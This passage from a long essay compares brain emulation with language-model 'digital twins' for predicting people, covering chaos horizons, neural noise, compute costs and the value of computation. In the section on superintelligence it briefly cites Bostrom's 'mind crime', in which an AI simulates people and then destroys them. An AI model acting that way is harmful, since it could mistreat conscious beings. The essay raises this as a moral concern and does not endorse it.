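A model with almost perfect parameters can still fail to predict the system it copies. Yu and Huang (2024), in *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, simulated a network of 200 artificial neurons and trained a second network to recover the first network's connections from its activity. The copy predicted the original well when the original settled into a steady state or a repeating cycle. When the original was chaotic, the copy's connections were still nearly right, but its forecasts were accurate only for a while and went wrong at different times for different neurons.

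In a chaotic system, a small initial error δ grows on average to δe^(λt) after time t. If Δ is the largest error the predictor can accept, the forecast remains useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

T is the prediction horizon, the growth rate λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, even much better measurement extends the horizon only slightly. At λ = 10 per second, making the initial error ten times smaller extends it by ln(10)/10, or about 0.23 seconds.

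| Reduction in the initial error | Extra prediction time at λ = 10 per second |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.23 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 0.69 seconds |
| 1 million times | 1.4 seconds |
| 1 trillion times | 2.8 seconds |

Extending the prediction horizon by a minute would require an initial error about 10^261 times smaller. Rounding in the computer also adds error, and *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) includes computational accuracy among the factors that set the horizon. Switching from 16-bit to 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps up to 13 more digits, would add at most about three seconds at this rate of error growth.

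Chaos doesn't always rule out longer forecasts in principle. Yadav, Shaidurov and Kadmon (2026) proved in *Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks* that in some very large chaotic networks, the exact past of one neuron determines its whole future. But in practice, the forecast horizon for these networks also grows only logarithmically with the number of components of the past signal that the forecaster can resolve.

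### One extra spike

Nobody knows λ for a human brain, so 10 per second is only an example. Experiments and simulations suggest that individual spikes can become unpredictable at least that quickly.

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, injected tiny currents into cortical neurons of anaesthetised rats. They estimated that one spike arriving at a neuron has a 1.9% chance of making it fire an extra spike. A cortical neuron connects to about 1,500 others, so one added spike causes about 28 more, give or take 13. If each of those also caused 28 more, and so on, the fifth step would add about 17 million spikes. In practice, extra spikes in inhibitory neurons cancel many of the others.

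In a second experiment, London and colleagues triggered single spikes in one neuron and recorded its neighbours. The neighbours' average firing rate rose by 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second during the first 10 to 20 milliseconds, close to the predicted 0.04 to 0.08.

In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) tested how a single spike affects a whole simulated cortex. Their model had a million branching neurons and almost half a billion synapses, with long-range connections based on a human brain scan. They ran it twice from the same state, without noise, adding one spike to one neuron in the second run. The extra spike eventually changed the activity of every neuron. On average, the total electrical activity took 400 milliseconds to diverge by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual fluctuations. Removing a spike had the same effect,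 and larger networks diverged faster.

Izhikevich and Edelman suggest this result could mean either that individual spikes are too volatile to matter and only their statistics matter, or that every spike helps determine what the brain does at a particular moment.

### Why behaviour is steadier than spikes

The evidence mostly favours the statistical reading. People reliably recognise faces, finish sentences and remember their names, even though their neurons never repeat exactly the same pattern of spikes. London and colleagues argue that the cortex amplifies small disturbances too strongly to carry information in the precise timing of every spike, except when a fast-changing stimulus sets that timing. They think it more likely relies on average firing rates across many neurons. Their estimate of this amplification comes from anaesthetised animals and assumes that a neuron's inputs simply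 add up, which may not be true in dendrites.

Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, found that individual spikes can be chaotic while overall activity stays steady in simulated networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that inhibit one another. Very small changes in voltage died out. Removing a single spike sent the network onto a different path within milliseconds, but one extra spike elsewhere soon made up for the missing one, so the average firing rate barely changed. For a network with 1,000 inputs per neuron and 10 spikes per second, their formula gives an exponential growth rate of about 9,000 per second for the difference between the two paths. At that rate, a tenfold better measurement would extend predictions of individual spikes by only a quarter of a millisecond. Predicting the average firing rate would hardly require knowing that the spike was missing.

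Input from the senses can also steady a chaotic network. In simulations from *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012), single cells in strongly chaotic networks sometimes fired at precise times in response to a changing input, between periods of less reliable firing.

However, small disturbances sometimes do affect behaviour. Besides effects on sensory decisions, *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* (Knauer and Stüttgen, 2019) reviews experiments in which activating one cortical neuron measurably affected movement or the state of the whole brain. These results are easiest to reconcile with stable behaviour if small disturbances matter mainly when the brain is close to a tipping point. For example, one extra spike might lead an undecided person to choose coffee over tea, but a few neurons wouldn't change the choice of someone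 who strongly prefers tea.

It is also hard to infer how chaotic a brain is from its usual activity. In the networks simulated in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf, 2024), making neurons start their spikes more abruptly greatly changed the strength and pattern of the chaos but barely changed firing rates or the irregularity of spikes. A point-neuron model could therefore match a brain's spike statistics and still be badly wrong about how long the brain's exact activity remains predictable. More detail would correct that mistake, but correcting it would not by itself make the activity predictable for longer.

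### The brain's own noise

Brains are also partly random at any level of detail above single molecules. Ion channels open and close unpredictably, and a spike that reaches a synapse doesn't always release transmitter. A person might therefore act differently in exactly the same situation, which limits how accurate any prediction can be.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer criterion for emulation, which is that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The behaviour of a model that meets this criterion is practically indistinguishable from something the real brain could have done. The emulation may diverge from the person, and two copies may diverge from each other, as long as each stays within the range expected from the original under the same noise.

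Once a model's error is below the noise, reducing it further soon does little to improve predictions. If the model's error is a third of the noise and independent of it, the typical total error is √(1 + 1/9) = 1.05 times the noise, only 5% worse than a perfect model's. Reducing the model's error to a tenth of the noise would bring the total to 1.005 times the noise.

This comparison assumes that the model's error is as random as the noise. A wrong parameter causes an error in the same direction every time, while random noise tends to cancel out. If part of the brain adds up a signal over 100 independent moments, the noise in the total grows tenfold but a constant error grows a hundredfold. An error that began at a tenth of the noise would then equal it. The softer criterion therefore has to hold over the whole predicted period, and for a person's habits as well as single responses.

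The human noise floor is hard to measure because remembering a question can change how someone answers it the second time. Experimenters could reset an emulation and repeat the question as often as they liked, but that would measure the emulation's variability, which may differ from the person's.

### Paying for many runs

Because of chaos and noise, a predictor may have to forecast how likely different courses of events are, instead of which one will happen. For example, nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next year, but past records give a good estimate of the chance. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting chaotic systems, scores these two kinds of forecast separately.

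A single run of an emulation produces only one of the possible outcomes. Suppose someone would accept an offer 80% of the time in a given situation. Even a perfect emulation, run once, would match the person's choice only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, because sometimes one would accept and the other would not. Running it many times would show that acceptance is more likely, and always predicting acceptance would be right 80% of the time.

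If the true probability is p, the typical error of an estimate from M independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/M). The total compute is the number of runs times the forecast length in seconds times the operations per simulated second. The table uses a one-minute forecast, with 10^16 operations per simulated second for an efficient level 4 model and 10^21 for level 5.

| Aim | Runs | Operations at level 4 | Operations at level 5 |
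|---|---|---|---|
| One possible course | 1 | 6 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Probability of an even choice, to within 5 percentage points | 100 | 6 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^24 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | 2,500 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Probability of a one-in-a-thousand event, to within a tenth of its value | 100,000 | 6 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^27 |

At the speed CerebroSim sustained on LineShine, 100 one-minute runs at level 5 would take nearly eight years. Several machines could easily split the work, since the runs don't need to exchange spikes. Runs on one machine could also share one stored copy of any synapses that don't change during the forecast.

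Simpler models have an advantage in estimating probabilities because they can be run more times with the same computation. One level 5 run takes as many operations as 100,000 level 4 runs. If a choice has a probability of 50%, a single level 5 run gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%, which is wrong by 50 percentage points. The 100,000 level 4 runs would have a sampling error of 0.16 points. Level 4 would therefore give the better estimate unless its missing detail shifted the probability by almost 50 points.

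### What the brain is about to encounter

A perfect brain model also needs the right inputs. What someone does in the next hour depends on who speaks to them, what they see and whether their phone rings. It also depends on the state of their body, including hunger, hormones and lack of sleep. Zanichelli and colleagues list such signals among the inputs an emulation needs. In the simulated fish circuit, even the exact equations forecast poorly without sensory input.

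Suppose someone accepts a request 90% of the time when rested and 40% when tired, and the predictor thinks each state is equally likely. The best forecast is a 65% chance of acceptance, and always predicting acceptance will be right 65% of the time. If the predictor knew whether the person was rested, it would predict acceptance when they were rested and refusal when they were tired, and be right 75% of the time. Data from a sleep tracker might provide that improvement, but modelling every protein in the brain would not.

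A brain's inputs are especially hard to predict when they come from other people. In a conversation, each person's words depend on the other's, so a small error about one speaker can change the rest of the conversation. Emulating both brains would double the computation and still produce a range of possible conversations.

### What better measurement would change

A superintelligence might overcome the problem of unmeasured parameters by measuring brains far better than people can. No known physical law prevents a machine from measuring receptor types, channel densities and synaptic strengths, or inferring them from how the brain responds when disturbed. With enough such data, a detailed model's extra parameters would no longer be a disadvantage.

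Better measurement would help much less with chaos, because how far ahead a model can predict grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. A superintelligence could instead keep measuring the brain and correcting its model, as weather forecasters do with new observations. Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, found that their simulated networks lose about one bit of information about their earlier state for every spike a neuron fires. If a human brain behaved the same way and its neurons each fired once per second, keeping the model matched to the brain would take about 10^11 bits of new measurements every second. The model would then follow the person's spikes closely, but could still forecast them only a short time ahead.

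Some of what looks like random noise at level 5 is the movement of individual molecules, which a machine could in principle measure and simulate at level 10. Simulating them would replace the noise with much faster chaos. In molecular simulations, small differences typically grow by a factor of e in about a picosecond (10^-12 seconds), so a tenfold better measurement would extend the exact forecast by only about two picoseconds. Quantum mechanics also limits how precisely anyone can know the molecules' starting positions and speeds.

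## How well can people be predicted without modelling their neurons?

Models that leave out neurons can predict people's survey answers almost as reliably as people reproduce their own answers two weeks later, using thousands of times less computation than a human-sized spiking network. They are much worse at predicting choices about real money and responses to unfamiliar questions. The most successful of these models are language models trained on human behaviour, which contain no model of a brain.

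### Models of brain regions

Levels 2 and 3 replace individual neurons with regions or populations. A neural mass model describes a population by its average activity. In a classic version that Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan published in 1972, excitatory neurons follow an equation that simplifies to

τ dE/dt = −E + S(aE − bI + P)

where E and I are the average activity of neighbouring excitatory and inhibitory neurons, a and b are the strengths of their connections, P is input from elsewhere, and τ sets how quickly activity changes. S is an S-shaped curve that stops activity from growing without limit. Inhibitory neurons have a similar equation. Depending on the numbers, the pair settles down or oscillates.

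The Virtual Brain, an open-source program, links many such models into a network, using diffusion imaging of a person's brain to set the strength of the links between regions. A network of 100 regions has about 10,000 links. Updating it 10,000 times per simulated second, with a few operations per link, takes several hundred million operations, which a phone could handle. The roadmap's figure for level 3 is 10^15 because it assumes 10^13 connections between much smaller populations.

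Researchers use region models to study brain rhythms, how epileptic seizures spread, and which regions tend to be active together. These models don't represent what someone sees, knows or wants, so they can't predict how that person will answer a question.

### Predicting brain scans

Newer models take in what a person sees and hears. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a network from Meta that predicts functional MRI scans of people watching films or listening to stories. Three existing AI models convert the pictures, sounds and words into numbers, which TRIBE v2 combines to predict activity at about 29,000 points in the brain, once per second.

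d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on 452 hours of brain scans from 25 people, then tested it on new people. In the dataset with the clearest scans, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the correlation for a typical participant's own scan.

Individual scans are harder to predict. An earlier version of TRIBE won a 2025 competition to predict the scans of four people watching unfamiliar films. *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (2025) reports that its average correlation was 0.21, which means it accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in the signal. Much of the rest may be noise that no model could predict, but accuracy was still rising with more training data.

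Preparing the inputs for TRIBE v2 took 128 graphics chips one day, and training took a single chip another day. At the chips' peak speed, that makes at most 1.4 × 10^21 operations, about as many as it takes to simulate one second of a human brain at level 5.

However, TRIBE v2 predicts only how a brain responds to a film or story. It doesn't cover people's actions, and d'Ascoli and colleagues consider that a fundamental limitation.

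### A language model trained on ten million choices

The alternative is to train a model directly on behaviour. Its builders, unlike those of a level 1 model, don't need to know what each part of the brain computes.

The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. The experiments include gambling games, memory tests and sorting objects into categories. Fine-tuning left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total.

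For each choice, Centaur receives the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, and calculates a probability for each option. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the option people chose (a geometric mean, converted from the published scores). The specialist models are existing psychological models of each task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialist model |
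|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Gambling task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Binz and colleagues also ran it through some experiments from start to finish, feeding its own choices back in. In one gambling task it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another, its runs showed a mix of strategies similar to human participants' strategies.

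Centaur may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict in these experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned 14 smaller language models on the same data. A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants when fine-tuning added enough parameters. Making the models larger hardly helped, which suggests that much of the remaining variation is random. However, a different training method might find patterns that this one misses.

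### Does Centaur need to think like a person?

Critics object that Centaur fits people's choices without capturing the process behind them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition and so can't become a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* says that it behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple experimental changes. Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from a human's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

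A model can predict people without a theory of how they think, but if it relies on shortcuts, it may fail when conditions change. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, looked for shortcuts by removing or changing information in four of Centaur's tasks. Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four. It also beat them when the instructions said always to press J, although a model following those instructions would have chosen J every time. On two tasks, it beat them when given only the previous choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

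Patterns in past choices can't fully explain Centaur's performance, because it did best with the full text. In a broader test of their own models across 27 experiments, Oh and Gobet hid what participants saw and what feedback they received, but kept the layout of the text and the list of past choices. This removed 76% of what the models had learned and made them worse than random guessing, so these models depend heavily on the content of the task.

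Fine-tuned models are still weak on new kinds of experiment. All 14 of Oh and Gobet's models beat the best model without fine-tuning on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on 18 experiments of new kinds. The larger models did better on these new kinds. Similarly, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that the much larger Centaur improves on Llama in new tasks. More parameters may therefore be worth the extra computation mainly in unfamiliar situations.

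### Simulating particular people

Centaur's only information about an individual is that person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Other researchers give a language model detailed information about one person and prompt it to answer as that person would. The result is often called a digital twin.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also took surveys and played games for real money, then repeated the surveys and games two weeks later. Early versions of the study reported that AI simulations of the participants, based on the interviews, predicted their survey answers 83% to 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers. The current version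 uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. The table shows its accuracy on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
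| Interview and survey answers, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Relative to self-consistency, the simulations based on interviews now score 87%, and those based on interviews and survey answers score 92%. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%, so these percentages are less impressive than they sound. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer and self-consistency each method closes. Demographic facts close 5% of it, interviews half, and interviews with survey answers two thirds.

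Self-consistency isn't an upper limit on prediction accuracy either. People's answers vary partly at random, so a simulation that always predicted each person's usual answer could match their later answers more often than their own earlier answers do.

The simulations did no better in the money games when they had more information. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. The simulated players too often chose whatever earned them the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

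### Larger and harder tests

Other researchers have built digital twins from questionnaires. The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first twins built from it predicted withheld answers with 71.7% accuracy, which is 88% of people's consistency when they answered the same questions again, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

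Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave these twins a harder test by inviting the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects including privacy, politics and luxury goods, and comparing 164 outcomes with the twins' predictions. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error, where the error is a share of the answer scale. They also measured how well the twins predicted differences between people.

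| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given the full set of answers were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than twins given 14 demographic facts. A correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

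The contrast with Park's results probably has several causes. Park's questions were closer to what the models already knew about each person. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng's studies deliberately covered new material. Park's current version may also use a stronger model. In any case, a high score on general attitudes doesn't show that a twin will predict its human counterpart's reactions to something new.

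The largest test of whether personal information improves predictions is a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, who assembled Psych-201, a dataset with data from 208,021 people. Adding facts such as a participant's age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers hardly changed how well models predicted that person's choices. One possible reason is that the models already had the participant's earlier choices, which may be more informative than a description.

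The same study found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people, and that the loss is larger in newer models. Park's simulations use an assistant model, so a model without that training, or one fine-tuned on human behaviour, might do better.

### What a prediction costs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses about two operations per parameter for each one. A 70-billion-parameter model running at ten tokens per second therefore needs

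2 × 7 × 10^10 × 10 = 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s

which is about 7,000 times less than the 10^16 operations per simulated second of an efficient human-sized spiking network. A 0.6-billion-parameter model like Oh and Gobet's would need only 1.2 × 10^10.

The 70-billion-parameter language model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, while storing one person's synapses takes 1.4 to 2.6 petabytes. One copy of the model can be used for everyone, and each person adds only an interview or a set of answers, which takes up well under a megabyte.

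The model has to process that information before it can answer. Park's interviews average 6,491 words, or roughly 9,000 tokens, and processing one of that length takes about 1.2 × 10^15 operations. The true figure is slightly higher because comparing each token with all the earlier ones adds some work for long texts. The estimate is about an eighth of what the spiking network needs for one simulated second, and the program can save the result and reuse it for later questions.

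Operations per simulated second is an awkward unit for a language model, which doesn't simulate the passage of time. The number of operations depends on how much text the model processes, not on whether the question concerns the next minute or the next year. Simulating a year with the spiking network would take 3 × 10^23 operations. Generating a 100-token answer about what someone will do next year takes 1.4 × 10^13, though the prediction may be poor.

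Training takes far more computation. A common rule is six operations per parameter per token of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter version took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, enough to run the spiking network in real time for 20 years. Centaur's fine-tuning took another five days on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or at most 1.3 × 10^20 operations, about 1/47,000 of the computation used to train Llama.

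The table divides the training compute among all the predictions anyone makes with the model, then adds each prediction's share to the 1.4 × 10^13 operations for a 100-token answer.

| Predictions sharing the training | Operations per prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 × 10^18 |
| 1 billion | 6 × 10^15 |
| 1 trillion | 2 × 10^13 |

A one-minute run of the spiking network takes 6 × 10^17 operations. After about ten million predictions, the language model would have used less computation in total than the spiking network, even including its training. Its advantage is larger if it already exists for other purposes, because then the only training to count is the fine-tuning. Emulation would also require scanning and model fitting to be done separately for each person.

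### What a diary leaves out

The diary example from Zanichelli and colleagues points to two weaknesses of behaviour-trained models, which can fail in unfamiliar situations and lack memories that were never recorded. Peng's results and the money games are evidence that these models do struggle in unfamiliar situations. A larger language model wouldn't help with unrecorded memories, because the information isn't in the data.

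The amount of missing information can be roughly estimated. Experiments by the mathematician Claude Shannon suggest that English text carries about one bit per letter, so one of Park's interviews contains about 40,000 bits. A person who wrote 500 words a day in a diary for 50 years would produce about 5 × 10^7 bits. Thomas Landauer estimated that a person has learned 1.5 × 10^9 bits, so the diary would hold less than 4% of that.

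Most predictions don't require most of that knowledge, and people share much of it. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A private memory matters when a decision depends on it. For example, someone who nearly drowned as a child might refuse a boat trip, and a model given only their politics and career would have no specific basis for predicting this. It could still give a sensible probability based on how often similar people refuse. Asking the person or looking at their past behaviour could improve that estimate.

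A model may not make good use of a person's writing even when it contains relevant clues. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their own text. Many predictions had a low average error only because they stayed close to the population average, which is a poor guide to people with unusually high or low scores. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

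None of these studies tests a behaviour-trained model and a neuron-level model on the same person, so they can't show how much accuracy an emulation's extra computation would add. A full comparison isn't yet possible because nobody has mapped a human connectome. A smaller one could use data from the man whose ratings of 30 pictures Lu and colleagues predicted with a correlation of 0.575. Researchers could give a language model his ratings of other pictures and a transcript of an interview with him, then have it predict the same 30 ratings.

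## Which level of detail would a superintelligence with limited resources pay for?

A superintelligence that only wanted to predict people would probably use models without neurons for nearly all of its predictions. One minute of level 5 emulation takes as much computation as four billion short answers from a language model, and no test so far shows that the emulation would predict a person better. A few detailed emulations could still be worth running to check the simpler models. A computer the size of a planet could easily simulate every living person's neurons, but even it could not simulate brains molecule by molecule.

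The choice of level matters morally as well as for accuracy. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, warned that an AI might mistreat conscious beings inside its own computations, which he called mind crime. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives the example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. Cost and accuracy can help to show whether a predictor would have a reason to run very detailed models, but they can't settle how much detail a model needs before it is conscious.

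Arbital's *Mindcrime* suggests that the search for accuracy leads towards detailed simulation. A rough model of an aeroplane might include only its shape, mass and engine power. Engineers need a model that also simulates the air flowing over the wings, and the better the model predicts, the more its calculations resemble a detailed simulation of the aeroplane in flight. Similarly, the best model of a person might contain something close enough to human thought to be conscious.

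Engineers usually stop well short of the most detailed model, though. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) describes how they can calculate turbulent air down to its smallest eddies, leave out the small eddies, or average the turbulence over time. Turbulence lacks scale separation, so the averaged model is only an approximation, but it is often good enough to design a wing. Whether a superintelligence predicting people would also use a less detailed model depends on how much the extra accuracy is worth.

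### When another computation is worth it

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a rule for deciding how long a machine should think before it acts. Each possible computation has a value:

value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing

The machine keeps computing as long as some computation has a positive value, and then acts (*Learning to select computations*, 2017). According to Hay, Russell and colleagues in *Selecting Computations* (2014), James Matheson and I. J. Good each proposed this idea in 1968, and Good wanted to use it to control how a chess program searches for moves.

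A machine deciding whether to run an emulation has to consider what else it could do with the same computing power. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* applies this rule to a program that can think longer about one problem, act, or turn to another. A predictor considering a minute of level 5 emulation would therefore have to compare it with 100,000 minutes of level 4, or with four billion language-model answers about other people and decisions.

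Under this rule, accuracy matters only if it could change the AI's decision. If the AI would make someone the same offer whether the chance of acceptance was 60% or 90%, finding out which is right would waste computation.

A simple case shows how much has to be at stake. Suppose an AI can either take a guaranteed $500,000 or make someone an offer that earns it $1 million if the person accepts and nothing otherwise. The AI doesn't know how likely the person is to accept, so it treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Before choosing, it can emulate the person for one minute to see whether the emulation accepts.

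If the emulation accepts, the AI's estimate of the person's chance of accepting rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which makes the offer worth about $667,000. If the emulation refuses, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the AI takes the certain $500,000. The average of the two results is about $583,000, so the run is worth about $83,000, or a twelfth of what the offer could earn. On Nvidia's B200 chips at peak speed, with electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a one-minute run at level 5 would use about $370 of electricity, far less than the run is worth.

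Each additional run adds less value. Hay and colleagues proved that the best strategy requires, on average, at most as many simulations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one simulation. Here, knowing the person's answer in advance would be worth $250,000, so the AI should run at most about 675 emulations on average.

A cheap model can make even the first emulation pointless. In the table, the AI already has an estimate from a cheaper source that is as informative as a given number of emulation runs. The table shows how much an accepted offer has to earn before one more run could be worth its electricity. The alternative is always a guaranteed payment of half that amount.

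| What the AI already knows is worth | Level 4 run ($0.004) | Level 5 run ($370) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.04 | $4,400 |
| 100 runs | $1.50 | $150,000 |
| 10,000 runs | $150 | $15 million |

These thresholds are lower than the real ones would be. They assume that the AI's estimate is exactly at the point where it would switch from one choice to the other, which is where one more run is most useful. They also assume that the emulation accepts exactly as often as the person would, and they leave out the price of chips and of scanning the brain.

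The rule is harder to apply when several improvements work only in combination. Hay and colleagues point out that a machine that evaluates each computation as though it were the last tends to stop too early, because changing a decision may take more than one result. Similarly, adding active dendrites to a brain model might not improve its predictions until the model also included the neuromodulators that affect those dendrites. A planner who tested one detail at a time would then wrongly reject both.

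*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies the same reasoning to people, treating human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. If this is roughly right, a predictor could sometimes predict what someone will do by calculating what a mind with the same limits on time and memory ought to do. This would be a level 1 model, which doesn't include neurons.

### How many people would fit on one machine

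Suppose the predictor has 10^21 FLOP/s, about a fifteenth of the combined peak speed of all the AI chips in the world. The table shows how many people it could simulate at once in real time. The last column does the same for a computer with the mass of a large planet, which could perform about 10^42 operations per second according to Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*

| Model | Operations per simulated second | People on 10^21 FLOP/s | People on a planet-sized computer |
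|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with 70 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10^12 | 700 million | 7 × 10^29 |
| Level 4, efficient program | 10^16 | 100,000 | 10^26 |
| Level 4, roadmap figure | 10^18 | 1,000 | 10^24 |
| Level 5, roadmap figure | 10^22 | 0.1 | 10^20 |
| Level 6 | 10^25 | 0.0001 | 10^17 |
| Level 9 | 10^30 | 10^-9 | 10^12 |
| Level 10 | 10^43 | 10^-22 | 0.1 |

The row for 10^18 also applies roughly to surrogate neurons that copy the behaviour of dendrites. With the lower estimate of 10^21 for level 5, the smaller machine could run one person instead of a tenth of one.

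On today's chips, memory would run out long before processing power. Reaching 10^21 FLOP/s takes about a million Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 petabytes of fast memory between them. One person's synapses need 1.4 to 2.6 petabytes, so only 30 to 57 different people would fit, though the chips have enough processing power for 100,000. Memory is therefore about 2,000 times more restrictive than processing power for an efficient level 4 program on these chips, whereas Bostrom wrote in 2003 that it seemed no more restrictive. Since runs of the same person can share one copy of the synapses, a predictor with this hardware would do better to run a few people many times than to run many people once, a limitation that language models don't have.

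At level 5, the planet-sized computer could run more than ten billion copies of each person now alive. At level 9, which tracks where protein complexes sit inside each cell, it could still run over 100 copies of each. Only level 10 is beyond its capacity, because by the roadmap's estimate one brain would need ten such computers.

Bostrom also estimates the computation needed to simulate every human mind that has ever existed. He multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and gets 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The correct product is 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, which is 15 times as much. The correction doesn't change his conclusion that one planet-sized computer could do it in a tiny fraction of a second.

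He based his figures for each mind on the retina and on synapse counts, so they correspond to level 4 or below. By the roadmap's figures for the higher levels, the same computer would take 1.5 seconds to run all those lives at level 5, 25 minutes at level 6, about five years at level 9 and nearly 50 trillion years at level 10.

The figure of 10^42 operations per second is a rough estimate that Bostrom took from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury. Heat could be a problem. If the computer were as big as Jupiter and erased one bit per operation, Landauer's principle implies that its surface would have to be about 1,100 °C to radiate the heat away. Reversible computing could reduce the heat. But even a machine a million times slower could run 10^14 people at level 5, so emulating neurons would still be feasible if the estimate were too high by that much.

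The level of detail a predictor can use depends on its computing power. A predictor with 10^21 FLOP/s could not emulate even one person in real time at the roadmap's level 5. A mature civilisation could emulate billions, but would have to decide whether the emulations improved its decisions enough to justify the computation.

### A few detailed runs among many cheap ones

A predictor can use more than one level of detail. Engineers often combine an accurate model that needs a lot of computation with a rougher one that needs little. One such method is multifidelity Monte Carlo, which Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger published in 2016 and also explain in their survey.

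Suppose a predictor wants to know what share of people would accept an offer, averaged over many people and circumstances. It runs the emulation on a small number of cases, m. It runs the cheap model on the same m cases and on many others, n in all. The estimate is

A_m + α(B_n − B_m)

where A_m is the emulation's average over the m cases, B_m is the cheap model's average over those same cases, and B_n is the cheap model's average over all n. The number α sets how strongly the cheap model's results affect the estimate.

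The bracketed term corrects for chance error in the selection of the m cases. If the low-compute model predicts 62% acceptance in the small group but 60% overall, the small group was probably slightly more inclined to accept than average, so the formula lowers the emulation's figure. Even a large bias in the low-compute model doesn't distort the estimate, because the same bias appears in both B_n and B_m and cancels out.

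The best division of work depends on two numbers. One is w, the cost of an emulation run divided by the cost of a cheap run. The other is ρ, the correlation between the two models' outputs from case to case. The best number of cheap runs for each detailed run is

√(w × ρ²/(1 − ρ²))

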